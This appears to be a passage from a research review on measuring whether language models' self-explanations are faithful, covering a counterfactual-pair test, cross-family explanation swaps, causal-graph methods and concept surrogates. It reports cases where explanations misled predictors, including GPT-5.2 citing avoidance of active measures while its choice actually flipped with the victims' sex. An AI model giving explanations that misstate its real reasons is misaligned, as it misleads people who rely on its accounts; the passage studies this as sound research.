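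A language model can also explain its own answers in words, and real examples that resemble the original can test whether the explanation is informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Their test has four steps:

1. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
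2. A search through the same data set finds another real case that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

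For Qwen3-32B's explanations, the predictors' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The gain was 10.3 of a possible 28.8 percentage points, or 36%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, the gain was between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues preferred real cases because earlier tests had inserted random words or relied on language-model edits. When they applied one such editing method to breast-cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. Most earlier tests also changed only one concept at a time, so they could not show whether an explanation captures how features work together.

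The search resembles matching, but imperfect matches do less harm here. The researchers filled in each description from a table, and the predictor sees every feature of both cases. If two patients differ in age and cholesterol, the predictor has to consider both differences, and nobody attributes the change in the answer to age alone. Confounding therefore does not bias the score, but the score also does not measure the effect of any single concept. Poor overlap is still a limitation, because unusual patients with no neighbour within two features drop out of the test.

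Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the three weaker predictors wrongly predicted a change 30% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 15% to 20% with it. The two stronger predictors made this error less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker three.

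Any plausible explanation would also produce most of the gain. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. The models apparently have some knowledge of themselves that models from other families lack, but it accounts for a small part of the gain.

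In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Comparing these two nearly identical cases showed that the explanation was misleading, without any estimate of a concept effect.

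### Causal graphs and linear surrogates

Calderon and Reichart, who helped create LIBERTy, have since returned to generated text in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a method for drawing a causal graph of the concepts that a language model appears to use. The method first discovers concepts that distinguish the classes and records which of them the model detects in each text. Real texts are too sparse to reveal a stable graph, so the method adds chains of generated counterfactuals before inferring the causal links. The paper applies it to three language models, on diagnosis, sentiment analysis and the grading of other models' answers. An analyst could use such a graph to decide which concepts to hold fixed when matching, although errors in the generated texts could also cause errors in the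 graph.

Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, questions how researchers evaluate surrogates, which are models that predict an image classifier's output from concepts. A complex surrogate can reproduce the output well even when the concepts explain little. Replacing the concepts with random ones should make the explanation less faithful, but earlier surrogates failed this check. Kumar instead proposes a linear surrogate and measures its error over all classes, not just the predicted one. The random-concept check would also suit explainers such as DiConStruct, whose high fidelity on real inputs does not show that its concepts explain the classifier's output.
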